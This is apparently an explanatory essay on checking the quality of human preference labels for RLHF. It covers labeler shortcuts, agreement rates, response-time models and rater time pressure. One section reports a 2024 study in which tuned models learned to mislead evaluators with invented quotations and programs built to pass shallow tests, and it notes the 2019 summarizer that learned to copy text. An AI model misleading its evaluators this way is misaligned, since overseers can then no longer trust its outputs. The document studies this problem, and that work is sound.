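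They also studied what happens when labelers know there is a test and earn a bonus for passing it. If labelers didn't adjust their effort, errors in the test would shrink exponentially as the vendor added questions. But a rational labeler facing a longer test can work just hard enough to stay slightly above the pass mark, which keeps the result uncertain. In their model, the variance in who passes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of questions. By that formula, going from 10 to 100 questions reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5. Real labelers don't calculate their effort this exactly, but the people who picked the longest option had found a similar way to do as little as the test allowed.

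Another approach is to show a labeler the same item twice and see whether the answer changes. This needs neither a known answer nor a second person, and it doesn't delay the label, so it would suit a 30-minute turnaround. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeler who judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. For a choice between two answers, the chance of giving the same answer twice is:

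$$P(\text{same answer}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Here δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a labeler who is always careful repeats the same choice 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items repeats it 86% of the time.

Liu and colleagues calculate that this method can identify careless labelers with fewer checks than expert review. On three of the four datasets they examined, so many of the comparisons were close that an expert would have to review 100 to 500 of a person's answers. If that person labels 1,000 items a week, the expert would be redoing a large part of the work, and the vendor might as well pay the expert to label the items instead.

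The calculation depends on δ being small, and it may not be. The ten people who repeated their judgments after three days picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If they were careful every time, δ would be 0.64, and a careful labeler would be much harder to tell from a careless one. Repeating items sooner would produce more matches, but some would come from labelers remembering their first answers.

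The model also assumes that careless labelers choose at random. But someone who always picks the longest option answers repeated items the same way and gets a perfect consistency score. Repeated items can therefore catch guessing, but a vendor still needs benchmarks in which the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer.

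## Reading agreement rates and finding shortcuts

Labelers who use the same shortcut agree with one another and with themselves. If enough labelers use it, the agreement rate goes up and the work looks better than it is. To find out whether labelers agree for the right reasons, a developer has to have its own researchers label some of the same items. It can then compare how often the researchers agree with one another, how often they agree with the labelers, and how often the labelers agree with one another.

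### Three rates from 2019

Ziegler and colleagues measured all three after they finished collecting data. For two of the tasks, they sampled 100 of the items that five labelers had answered, and two of the authors labeled each one. The original GPT-2 had written all the options in these items.

| Who made the same choice | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
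| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |

The margins look like standard errors, since the standard error of a 62% rate on 100 items is 4.9 points.

Labelers agreed with the authors more often than with one another when judging happy continuations, but less often when judging Reddit summaries.

In the main text of the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% and 46% as the agreement rates between authors and labelers, but in this table those are the rates between two labelers. The table is the better source because it lists every rate with its margin. The smaller margins also make sense for pairs of labelers, because each item had answers from five labelers but only two authors.

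### What guessing alone would produce

A simple model shows what the rates would be if labelers differed from the authors only through carelessness. Suppose a labeler judges as an author would on a share η of the items and picks at random on the rest. Write *P*_AA for the agreement rate between two authors, *P*_AL for an author and a labeler, and *P*_LL for two labelers:

$$P_{AL} = \tfrac14 + \eta\left(P_{AA}-\tfrac14\right), \qquad P_{LL} = \tfrac14 + \eta^2\left(P_{AA}-\tfrac14\right)$$

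The share is squared in the second equation because two labelers beat chance only when both of them are really judging. Solving the first equation for η and putting the result into the second gives a prediction for two labelers:

$$P_{LL} = \tfrac14 + \frac{\left(P_{AL}-\tfrac14\right)^2}{P_{AA}-\tfrac14}$$

| | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items judged as an author would (η) | 51% | 36% |
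| Predicted agreement between labelers | 35% | 30% |
| Observed agreement between labelers | 38% | 46% |

The predictions have the same margins of error as the rates used to calculate them, about 5 points for the continuations and 4 for the summaries. The observed rate for the continuations is well within that margin, so carelessness is enough to explain the labels. The observed rate for the summaries is 16 points above the prediction, or about four standard errors, so the labelers seem to have shared a criterion that the authors did not.

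That criterion was probably easy to apply. For the overall rate to reach 46%, two labelers who both departed from the authors' standard would have to pick the same summary about 65% of the time. The authors, working carefully, picked the same summary only 61% of the time.

The model assumes that careless labelers choose evenly among the four options, that careful ones choose exactly as the authors do, and that carelessness is equally likely on every item. The last assumption matters most. If labelers judged the easy items and guessed on the hard ones, they would be careful on the same items and so agree with one another more often than the model predicts.

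Labelers being careful on the same items can explain only some of their agreement with each other. In the extreme case, where every labeler is careful on exactly the same items, two labelers agree as often as an author and a labeler do, which is 38% for the summaries. The observed rate between labelers is 46%, which is higher, but only by about one and a half standard errors. The rates are therefore a good reason to look for a shared criterion, but they don't prove that one exists.

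The conclusion also depends on the table being right. If its two middle rows were switched, as the paper's main text implies, the model would predict 37% agreement for the summaries against an observed 38%, and carelessness would be enough to explain that rate. The continuations would instead have the unexplained agreement. But the summarizer's learned behavior supports the table as printed.

### The summarizer that copied

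The figures below, for the model tuned on 60,000 labels, come from Ziegler and colleagues and, for the human-written summaries, from OpenAI's announcement.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole by the tuned model | 71% | 98% |
| Sentences copied whole in human-written summaries | 1% | 3% |
| Accurate summaries from the tuned model | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries from the original model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
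| Labelers preferred the tuned model to human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Labelers preferred the source's first three sentences to human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Labelers preferred the source's first three sentences to the tuned model | 55% | 60% |

The authors judged accuracy themselves. They often labeled results this way to check on a model, but they were uneasy about publishing their own judgments and did so only here.

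The model opened 28% of its Reddit summaries and 78% of its news summaries with the source's first three words. The rate fell to 0.2% when a Reddit post began with a word like "hi" or "so", and to 1.4% when a news article had a colon in its first three words, which usually marks a label such as "Winner:". The model may not have learned this selectivity from the labelers, because the original GPT-2 also skipped these openings almost every time.

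Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that the instructions asked for accuracy, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate.

A comparison with a second model, which they tuned after it had learned from human-written summaries, supports this. It copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. The paraphrasing models often swapped names or ran unrelated sentences together. Someone who cared about accuracy might therefore have preferred the copying model to this one, as labelers did on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

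Labelers also preferred a source's first three sentences to a summary written by a person. Accuracy doesn't explain this preference, because Ziegler and colleagues thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Their second explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than deciding whether it covers the main point. Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to catch this because online collection made quality control harder, but that doesn't show whether haste caused the habit.

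OpenAI's next project offers a check on the second explanation, and the answer seems to differ between news and Reddit. On news articles, the 2020 labelers also preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues found their reasons sound. Much of the preference came from length. The opening sentences averaged 475 characters and a quality score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 314 characters and 5.54 for the human-written summaries. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated a score of 5.68 for the opening sentences, only slightly above the human-written summaries.

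On Reddit posts, the 2020 labelers rated copied openings poorly. In one post, a woman asks for help because her boyfriend is neglecting his studies and their relationship to play a video game. The first two sentences greet readers and say that the couple have been dating for a year and it has been great. As a summary, these sentences scored 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 2 overall, while the human-written summary scored 7 overall. A labeler who followed the rule about copying would choose the two copied sentences over the human-written summary.

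The 2019 labelers' 97% preference for copied openings on Reddit therefore seems to reflect a wrong criterion they shared, while their 89% preference on news may have been mostly reasonable. The comparison is imperfect because Stiennon and colleagues used a filtered set of posts and had trained their labelers to agree with them.

Copying also can't account for all of the unexplained agreement on Reddit summaries. The items in that sample had options from the original GPT-2, which copied only about 4% of its sentences on Reddit posts. If each summary had three sentences and the copied ones were spread evenly, about 36% of the items would contain a copied sentence. On the rest, labelers must have agreed for some other reason, such as preferring longer summaries or ones with phrases taken from the post. Ziegler and colleagues don't report testing either explanation.

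### Testing labels against a suspected rule

A developer who suspects a shortcut can apply it mechanically to every item and count how often it matches the labeler's answer. Stiennon and colleagues did this for length and copying. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so differences in quality between models couldn't affect the result.

| How often a labeler's choice matched | Reddit posts | News articles |
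|---|---|---|
| Another labeler's choice | 69% | 67% |
| The longer summary | 54% | 62% |
| The summary with more copied text | 58% | 50% |

On Reddit posts, each rule predicts labelers' choices only slightly better than a coin flip, so these labelers can't have relied on either rule for most items. On news articles, picking the longer summary predicts a labeler's choice almost as well as a second labeler's choice does.

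That doesn't prove the labelers were taking a shortcut, because a longer news summary usually covers more of the article and an honest labeler would often prefer it too. To tell honest labelers from those taking a shortcut, the developer needs items where the rule gives the wrong answer, like the benchmarks Scale AI added to catch people who always picked the longest option.

Stiennon and colleagues created items of this kind for Reddit posts. Some labelers edited summaries to improve them, and others compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which. The second group preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76% of the time when it was shorter. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the edited version higher 89% of the time when it was longer and 66% when it was shorter.

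The labelers and the reward model evaluated the same edits, so the 10-point difference between them on the shorter ones suggests that the reward model had a bias toward length beyond any the labelers had. The labelers' own slight preference for longer edits may not have been a bias, since adding a missing point probably improves a summary more than trimming a few words.

The developer can also ask labelers about shortcuts. Nakano and colleagues sent WebGPT's contractors a questionnaire that asked whether they had found any shortcuts to do the task more quickly, and what they were. Labelers will answer honestly only if they don't expect to lose work over their answers. If the developer presents the question as a way to improve the tools, it may also learn about harmless shortcuts worth teaching to everyone.

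### Comparing rates between projects

Agreement rates in OpenAI's later projects were much higher than in 2019:

| Project | Choice | Labeler and researcher | Two labelers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Best of four | 38% | 46% | 61% |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | Better of two | 77% | 72% | 73% |
| 2021, WebGPT | Better of two, or a tie | 74% | 73% | Not reported |
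| 2022, InstructGPT, training team | Ranking | Not reported | 72.6% | Not reported |
| 2022, InstructGPT, held-out labelers | Ranking | Not reported | 77.3% | Not reported |

Part of the increase comes from offering fewer options. Suppose two people both know the best answer on half the items and guess on the other half. With two options, they match on half of their guesses and agree on 75% of all items. With four options, they match on only a quarter of their guesses and agree on 62.5%, even though they know just as much.

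We can correct for this by subtracting the agreement rate expected from guessing, then dividing by 100% minus that rate. After this correction, agreement between OpenAI's researchers was about the same in 2019 (48%) and 2020 (46%), but agreement between labelers and researchers did increase, from 17% to 54%.

The correction is still rough because people rarely guess among all four options. Two people who both rule out the same two summaries and pick randomly between the others will agree half the time rather than a quarter. How often this happens depends on how different the options are, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

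Projects also count ties differently. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other made a choice. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs. One calls 20 of them ties, the other always makes a choice, and they choose the same answer on 60 of the remaining 80. They agree 75% of the time by Stiennon's method and 70% by WebGPT's. Counted the same way, the two projects' rates are therefore closer than they appear, or WebGPT's may even be higher.

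The rates also cover different items. The 2020 figures of 77% and 73% come from comparisons between summaries by one early model, chosen because the researchers had labeled the most items there. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. WebGPT's figures come from about 100 tasks that the researchers and all the labelers completed, which is too few for the one-point difference between 74% and 73% to be meaningful.

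Agreement also falls when the options become more alike. In the 2020 project, two labelers agreed on 71% of pairs written by the larger model before it learned from human feedback, and on about 60% (plus or minus 6 points) of pairs written by the tuned version. If agreement falls during a project, the labelers may have gotten worse, or the model may have become more consistent, leaving them less to choose between.

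The comparison between rates within one project matters most. On summaries by the early model, the 2020 labelers agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, by one of the paper's calculations, but with one another only 69% of the time. This reverses the 2019 pattern for Reddit summaries and shows no sign of a criterion that only the labelers shared.

The 2020 rates can't be exact, because they show more agreement between the two groups than within either one. That couldn't happen with exact rates if everyone had judged the same items independently. Chance probably explains part of the gap, along with differences in which items each pair of people judged.

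### Why high agreement can mislead

Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead everyone to adopt the most confident person's view, and the agreement rate rises just as much either way.

Training labelers has a similar effect. The 77% agreement rate from 2020 shows that labelers learned to apply OpenAI's standard for a summary, but it doesn't show that readers would want summaries that meet that standard.

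Chance alone probably doesn't explain why InstructGPT's unscreened, held-out labelers agreed with each other more often than its training labelers did, given margins of error of 1.5 and 1.3 points. The held-out labelers could have been better judges, been given easier items or relied on simpler cues. Without the researchers' own labels on the same items, the agreement rate isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

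The InstructGPT team also tested whether its reward models had merely learned the habits of particular labelers. It split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested these on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by new labelers, so individual habits made little difference. But the test would not detect a shortcut that all the labelers used, because the fifth group would be using it too.

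### One label or several

More votes help when labelers disagree because of carelessness. In 2020, using three votes instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to about 81% if the labelers had differed from the researchers independently of one another. The shortfall suggests that they tended to differ from the researchers on the same items, either because those items were close calls or because the labelers saw them in the same way.

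Majority voting doesn't remove a shortcut that most labelers share. The 2019 evaluation used the majority vote of three labelers for each item, and the 97% preference for copied Reddit openings came from those votes. If each of three labelers independently has a 70% chance of using the same shortcut, at least two of them will use it on about 78% of items, so voting makes the shortcut more common in the data.

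Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, and their measurements give a rough idea of what they gained by doing so. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so spreading three labels over three comparisons, rather than using them all on one, would add about 1.7 points. They don't report how much the cleaner majority labels would have improved the reward model, so it isn't clear that one label was the better choice. Noise in the labels does seem to have done the reward model little harm, since discarding the weaker labelers' work didn't help.

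Test sets need several labels per example because errors there distort every later decision about which model is better. On the early model's summaries, the majority choice of at least three labelers matched the researchers 84% of the time, compared with 78% for one labeler. Single labels are enough for most of the training data, but a small random sample of it also needs several labels because agreement rates can't be calculated from single labels.

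### Telling error from disagreement

So far the researchers' judgment has been the standard. On questions with no single right answer, the developer also has to work out which disagreements to keep.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in preference data into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear tasks or differences in style between the answers, rather than from noise. For example, a request for "a short poem about spring" leaves open whether the poem should rhyme, so two careful labelers can choose different poems. More votes would show which interpretation is more common, but neither choice would be an error.

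*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement between labelers by its cause. Disagreement is noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and the developer should fix it. It is signal if labelers have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and the developer should record and study it. The distinction is useful, but the labels look the same in both cases, so the developer needs some way to find the cause.

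*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes filtering out logically inconsistent labels as errors, while keeping differences in judgment that leave the basic preference intact. The reward model then learns a range of possible scores for each answer, with a probability for each score, instead of a single number. Filtering removes mistakes that the developer can verify, but not labels from people who consistently follow a shortcut.

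Another approach compares how often labelers agree with themselves and with each other. If they differ only because everyone is a little inconsistent, a labeler's second answer to an item should match someone else's answer about as often as it matches the labeler's own first answer. If labelers repeat their own choices 85% of the time but match other people's only 70% of the time, they differ in some lasting way.

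For some tasks this second comparison isn't possible. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own past questions, some of which drew on personal details about them. Nobody else could say which answer they would rather receive, so the only check was whether they made the same choice again.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should run such checks before deciding how to combine people's answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

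- **Non-attitudes:** the person has no real preference and answers because the task requires it. Repeated items expose this, and the developer should drop these answers or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences:** the person forms a view on the spot, which changes with the wording or context. Asking the same thing in different words exposes this.
- **Measurement artifacts:** the answer reflects a fault in the task, such as a criterion that people understand differently. The developer should fix the instructions or screen the labelers.
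- **Genuine preferences:** the answer stays stable over time and across wordings. If people still differ, the difference is worth keeping.

Their example of a measurement artifact is the word "helpful", which could mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each labeler may answer consistently, so showing them the same item twice can't reveal the problem. The same would be true of a labeler who took "accurate" to mean "copied from the source".

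In two existing datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators do more than add random noise. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of annotators will flip some close votes, so a developer who repeats this analysis should also remove the same number at random and compare. Inconsistent annotators may also include people who find the questions hard because they see merit in both sides, and dropping them would make the remaining group look more certain than people are.

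Ghafouri and colleagues suggest catching criteria that labelers have misunderstood by comparing how different groups respond to the same items, or by asking annotators how they interpret the question. A developer can start with the items where most labelers agree with one another but not with the researchers, and ask a few labelers to explain their choices. If the labelers say only that the sentence appears in the source, the instructions need changing. If they point to something the human-written summary left out, the researchers may have to change their own labels.

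## What time pressure does to a labeler's judgment

A labeler who relies on a shortcut may have misunderstood the task or may be working too fast. The 30-minute turnaround in the 2019 project set a deadline for each item rather than a working pace for the labeler, so it is not enough to explain any haste.

### Turnaround, timers and pay

People use "time pressure" for three arrangements. A short turnaround limits the total time before an item comes back, including its wait in a queue. A time limit on each judgment cuts the labeler off, often with a timer on the screen. Pay per item sets no limit, but labelers who work faster earn more per hour.

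A vendor can meet a short turnaround without rushing its labelers if it has enough of them. To return 5,000 labels an hour, it needs about 42 people working at a time if each judgment takes 30 seconds, or about 167 if each takes two minutes. At one point in 2019, Scale AI had people sitting idle.

The fast turnaround left no time to review labels. Without review, a labeler paid a fixed amount per item earns more by rushing until a test catches them. Suppose an item pays 5 cents. A labeler who spends 30 seconds on each item earns $6 an hour, and one who picks the longest option in 5 seconds earns $36. If the vendor needs 200 items to notice, the second labeler has made $10 in 17 minutes, more than the first makes in an hour. The threat of removal deters only labelers who expect many more hours of work from the vendor.

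The companies' own accounts mostly fit this explanation. Both Scale AI and Ziegler and colleagues describe shortcuts that saved labelers time and that quality checks missed, at least at first. Neither mentions a timer or labelers running out of time.

The evidence that labelers rushed is weaker for the summaries than for the style tasks. Scale AI saw the time spent per item fall on the style tasks, while OpenAI inferred the summary labelers' motive from their choices and published no timings.

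Labelers paid by the hour don't earn more by rushing, but slow work costs their employer more, which gives the employer a reason to set a pace. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, required new labelers to meet a minimum speed. A 2026 review, *Counting on Consensus*, recommends hourly rates based on how long the work is observed to take, with more pay for complex items and no excessive time caps. It warns that a flat rate per item can leave slow, careful annotators with very low effective wages.

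### How much slower collection helped in 2020

OpenAI's 2020 summaries were much better than those from 2019, and its labelers agreed with its researchers more often. OpenAI had stopped asking for labels within 30 minutes, but it had also changed nearly everything else, so the improvements don't show how much the deadline had affected the labelers' judgment.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnaround | About 30 minutes | Large batches |
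| Contact with researchers | Through Scale AI | Chat room, office hours, video calls |
| Instructions for Reddit posts | Under 60 words, plus examples | A long document, with training and feedback |
| Answer | Best of four | Nine-point scale for two summaries |
| Summary length | Up to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens |
| Posts | Reddit posts cut to 500 tokens | 123,169 posts, filtered for quality and for topics most people understand |
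| Model | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3 style, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point of the main model | No training on human-written summaries | Trained on human-written summaries |

Neither project compared labels collected quickly with labels collected slowly, a comparison that would isolate the effect of turnaround time. The 2019 project collected all its labels, even the offline ones, under the fast requirement, and the 2020 project collected none quickly.

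Some of the improvement clearly didn't depend on slower labeling. Ziegler and colleagues used fast labeling in 2019, yet the model they had first trained on human-written summaries copied far less than their main model. All of the 2020 policies began with the same kind of training, so they would probably have copied less even with fast labeling.

OpenAI also made little use of the safeguards that the 30-minute limit had ruled out, since it still collected only one label for most comparisons. The training, feedback and fuller instructions probably deserve more of the credit, and they don't need a long turnaround. A vendor can train people for a week and then ask for each label within half an hour.

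The labelers may also have spent longer on each item in 2020. They had to write down their first interpretation of each summary, which kept them from choosing at a glance. The project took thousands of hours, and even 2,000 hours spread over 64,832 comparisons would be nearly two minutes each, although some of the time went to training and to scoring summaries.

Still, slower collection probably helped indirectly, because batches gave the researchers time between rounds to look at disagreements and talk to labelers. Stiennon and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to both the move to batches and the closer contact, and their data can't be used to separate the two effects.

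### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of people working against a timer. They asked whether tuning on human feedback makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators on Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators didn't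 know whether an output came from before or after tuning.

For the reading task, the researchers tuned the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. They trained one on general preferences from users who compared chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about passages like those in the task. For programs, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

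| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, task-specific judgments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Rise in outputs that evaluators approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after tuning | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after tuning | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

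The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the task-specific version, evaluators did worse than chance.

The tuned models' errors had become harder to catch in a quick check. In one reading example, the model backed its wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator commented that the statistics showed the answer was right. The tuned models' programs were harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests. One wrong program from a tuned model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untuned model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

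Evaluators had three minutes for the reading task, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They had to search for the relevant part and couldn't check every quotation. They used the full three minutes before and after tuning. The students averaged 540 seconds on the original model's programs and 558 on the tuned model's, close to their 600-second limit. So the extra errors didn't come from people trying less hard.

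Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their results don't show how many errors more time would have prevented. They do show that unhurried labels aren't enough to keep a model from becoming misleading. The task-specific reward model was trained on labels from people who worked without a time limit, and the policy trained on it still became much more misleading. When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the gap between what the reward measured and what was true mattered even when the labelers hadn't been rushed.

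On the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Someone who guessed would have averaged $2.25 for a few seconds' work, yet evaluators used all the time they had. So pay per item doesn't always lead to haste, at least among people whom the researchers have screened and who earn more for being right. This kind of bonus is hard to use on ordinary preference data because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

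According to *Counting on Consensus*, studies have found that strict limits on the time per item reduced annotators' performance and satisfaction, and that long sessions without breaks made their answers more variable. But the same limit may be strict for one task and generous for another. A developer can test whether a limit is too strict for a task by giving similar groups of labelers the same items with limits of, say, 3, 10 and 20 minutes, and comparing their answers with those of researchers who have no limit.

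### How long judgments take without a hard limit

In the full procedure for comparing WebGPT's answers, labelers rated each answer's sources and marked how well each of its claims was supported, then compared the two answers. For most of the project, Nakano and colleagues required all of this for only 10% of items. On the rest, labelers could skip everything except the final comparison. Labelers still averaged about ten minutes per comparison, and they were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to hurry. The researchers knew labeling tasks are supposed to be quick and repeatable, but saw no easy way to break this one into much simpler parts.

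Other comparisons take less time because there is less to check. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, people with at least a bachelor's degree took about three minutes on average to compare a pair of responses, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. Annotators agreed about 67% of the time, compared with 73% for WebGPT. The tasks and the people were different, so this doesn't show that WebGPT's seven extra minutes per comparison raised agreement.

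People doing the same task also work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of stories on six qualities. The overall median was 5.2 minutes per pair, but individual medians ranged from 1.8 to about 7 minutes. Each pair contained about 900 words, so someone who spent 1.8 minutes reading it all would have read about 500 words a minute and had no time left to think about the six ratings.

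The researchers kept their fast annotator's data. The annotator had worked at a steady pace, and removing their data changed the results no more than removing a slower annotator's did. A steady pace is weak evidence of care, however, since someone who skimmed from the start would also work steadily. The researchers acknowledge that noise may still have contributed to the group's low agreement.

Labelers can get faster without their work getting worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labeled the sentiment of tweets. The median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, presumably because the annotators had learned the task. They spent about the same time on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where all three disagreed, and the researchers concluded that speed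 and quality had changed independently.

In the same data, each of the three annotators began giving the same label to longer runs of consecutive tweets, and for two of them the change was clearest from the fifth batch on. They may have been tiring or falling into a habit, or the later tweets may have been more alike. A vendor who monitors only the average time would miss this, so repeated answers are worth tracking too.

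### When a fast answer means a strong preference

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so some researchers use decision time as a sign of how strong a preference is, which the choice alone doesn't show. Recording the time is free and adds no work for the labeler.

The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model. In it, a person gathers evidence for each answer, with some random noise, and chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) writes the evidence after time τ as:

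$$S(\tau) = d\,\tau + B(\tau), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$$

Here *d* is the gap between the scores the person would give the two answers, and *B*(τ) is random noise. The person picks *y*₁ if *S* reaches ½ first and *y*₀ if it reaches −½ first. Standard results for this process give the chance of picking *y*₁ and the average decision time:

$$P(y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{1}{2d}\tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

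The formula for the choice is the Bradley–Terry model that reward models already use. The formula for time adds something new, as a few values show:

| Score gap (*d*) | Chance of picking the preferred answer | Average time, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

When the gap between two options is small, the choices carry most of the information. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 changes the choice probabilities a lot but the response time very little. When the gap is large, the choice is almost certain, but doubling the gap from 4 to 8 still cuts the response time by about half. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also concludes that response times add information beyond the choices when preferences are strong.

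Together, the two measurements recover the gap itself:

$$d = \frac{P(y_1)-\tfrac12}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

*In-Context Reward Adaptation* uses this relationship to help a reward model adapt to people whose preferences it hasn't seen. The paper proves that choices alone aren't always enough to do this, but are enough when combined with response times. The proof assumes that several people share exactly the same preferences and decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

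Real response times are messier, and other methods try to allow for that. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a loss designed to keep small errors in estimating response times from biasing the reward model. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a rough sign of preference strength, without modeling their full distribution.

For long answers, though, most of the recorded time is reading. A labeler may spend four minutes on an easy choice between two essays and ten seconds on a hard choice between two sentences. A developer would at least have to compare each recorded time with how long the same person usually takes on texts of that length.

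Shortcuts are a more serious problem. If a labeler picks the longest option in 5 seconds, a method that infers preference strength from response time will treat that choice as a very strong preference. Careless labels could then influence the reward model more than careful ones. Before using response times, a developer should check that fast labelers also get the right answer on benchmark tasks where the obvious shortcut fails. Timers and pay per item also make response times harder to interpret, because they give people reasons to answer quickly that are unrelated to their preferences.

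### Time limits in current labeling work

Much of today's evidence about working conditions comes from the workers themselves. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The most common employers were the vendors Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

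Some vendors give each task an "average estimated time". More than half of the workers given such estimates felt the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of respondents also said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, which makes any time limit harder to meet.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The sample includes content moderators and search raters as well as people who judge AI answers. The results are good evidence that many workers feel rushed, but they don't show how many errors rushing causes.

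Many of the same workers also had too little to do. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. At the survey's median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, three unpaid hours lower the effective wage to about $13.60, and eight lower it to about $11.75. A vendor that promises a fast turnaround needs people on standby, so its workers may wait unpaid even if nobody hurries them once a task arrives. However, the survey doesn't link the waiting to turnaround, and tasks may run out for other reasons.

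Ten people who rate Google's AI products told the Guardian that their deadlines kept getting tighter, according to an excerpt in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater at GlobalLogic said her timer fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 about six months after she started. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each. If a task had two responses, reading them would take about four minutes, leaving 11 to fact-check and rate them. That may be enough for a simple question, but probably not for one about a medical treatment.

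Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes Google's reply that the ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google disputes the account of how it uses the ratings but doesn't address the deadlines. If Google is right, hurried ratings could still mislead it about which version of a product is better.

Shorter limits go back at least to 2023, when Bloomberg interviewed six contract workers who were rating Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bloomberg reported, as quoted by OSnews, that documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, on subjects that included medication doses and state laws. In one task, workers were asked to check sentences from an AI answer against their sources, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Wen and colleagues also gave their evaluators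 three minutes, and those evaluators made many mistakes. The Bard tasks may have involved much less text, so the raters' error rate could have been quite different.

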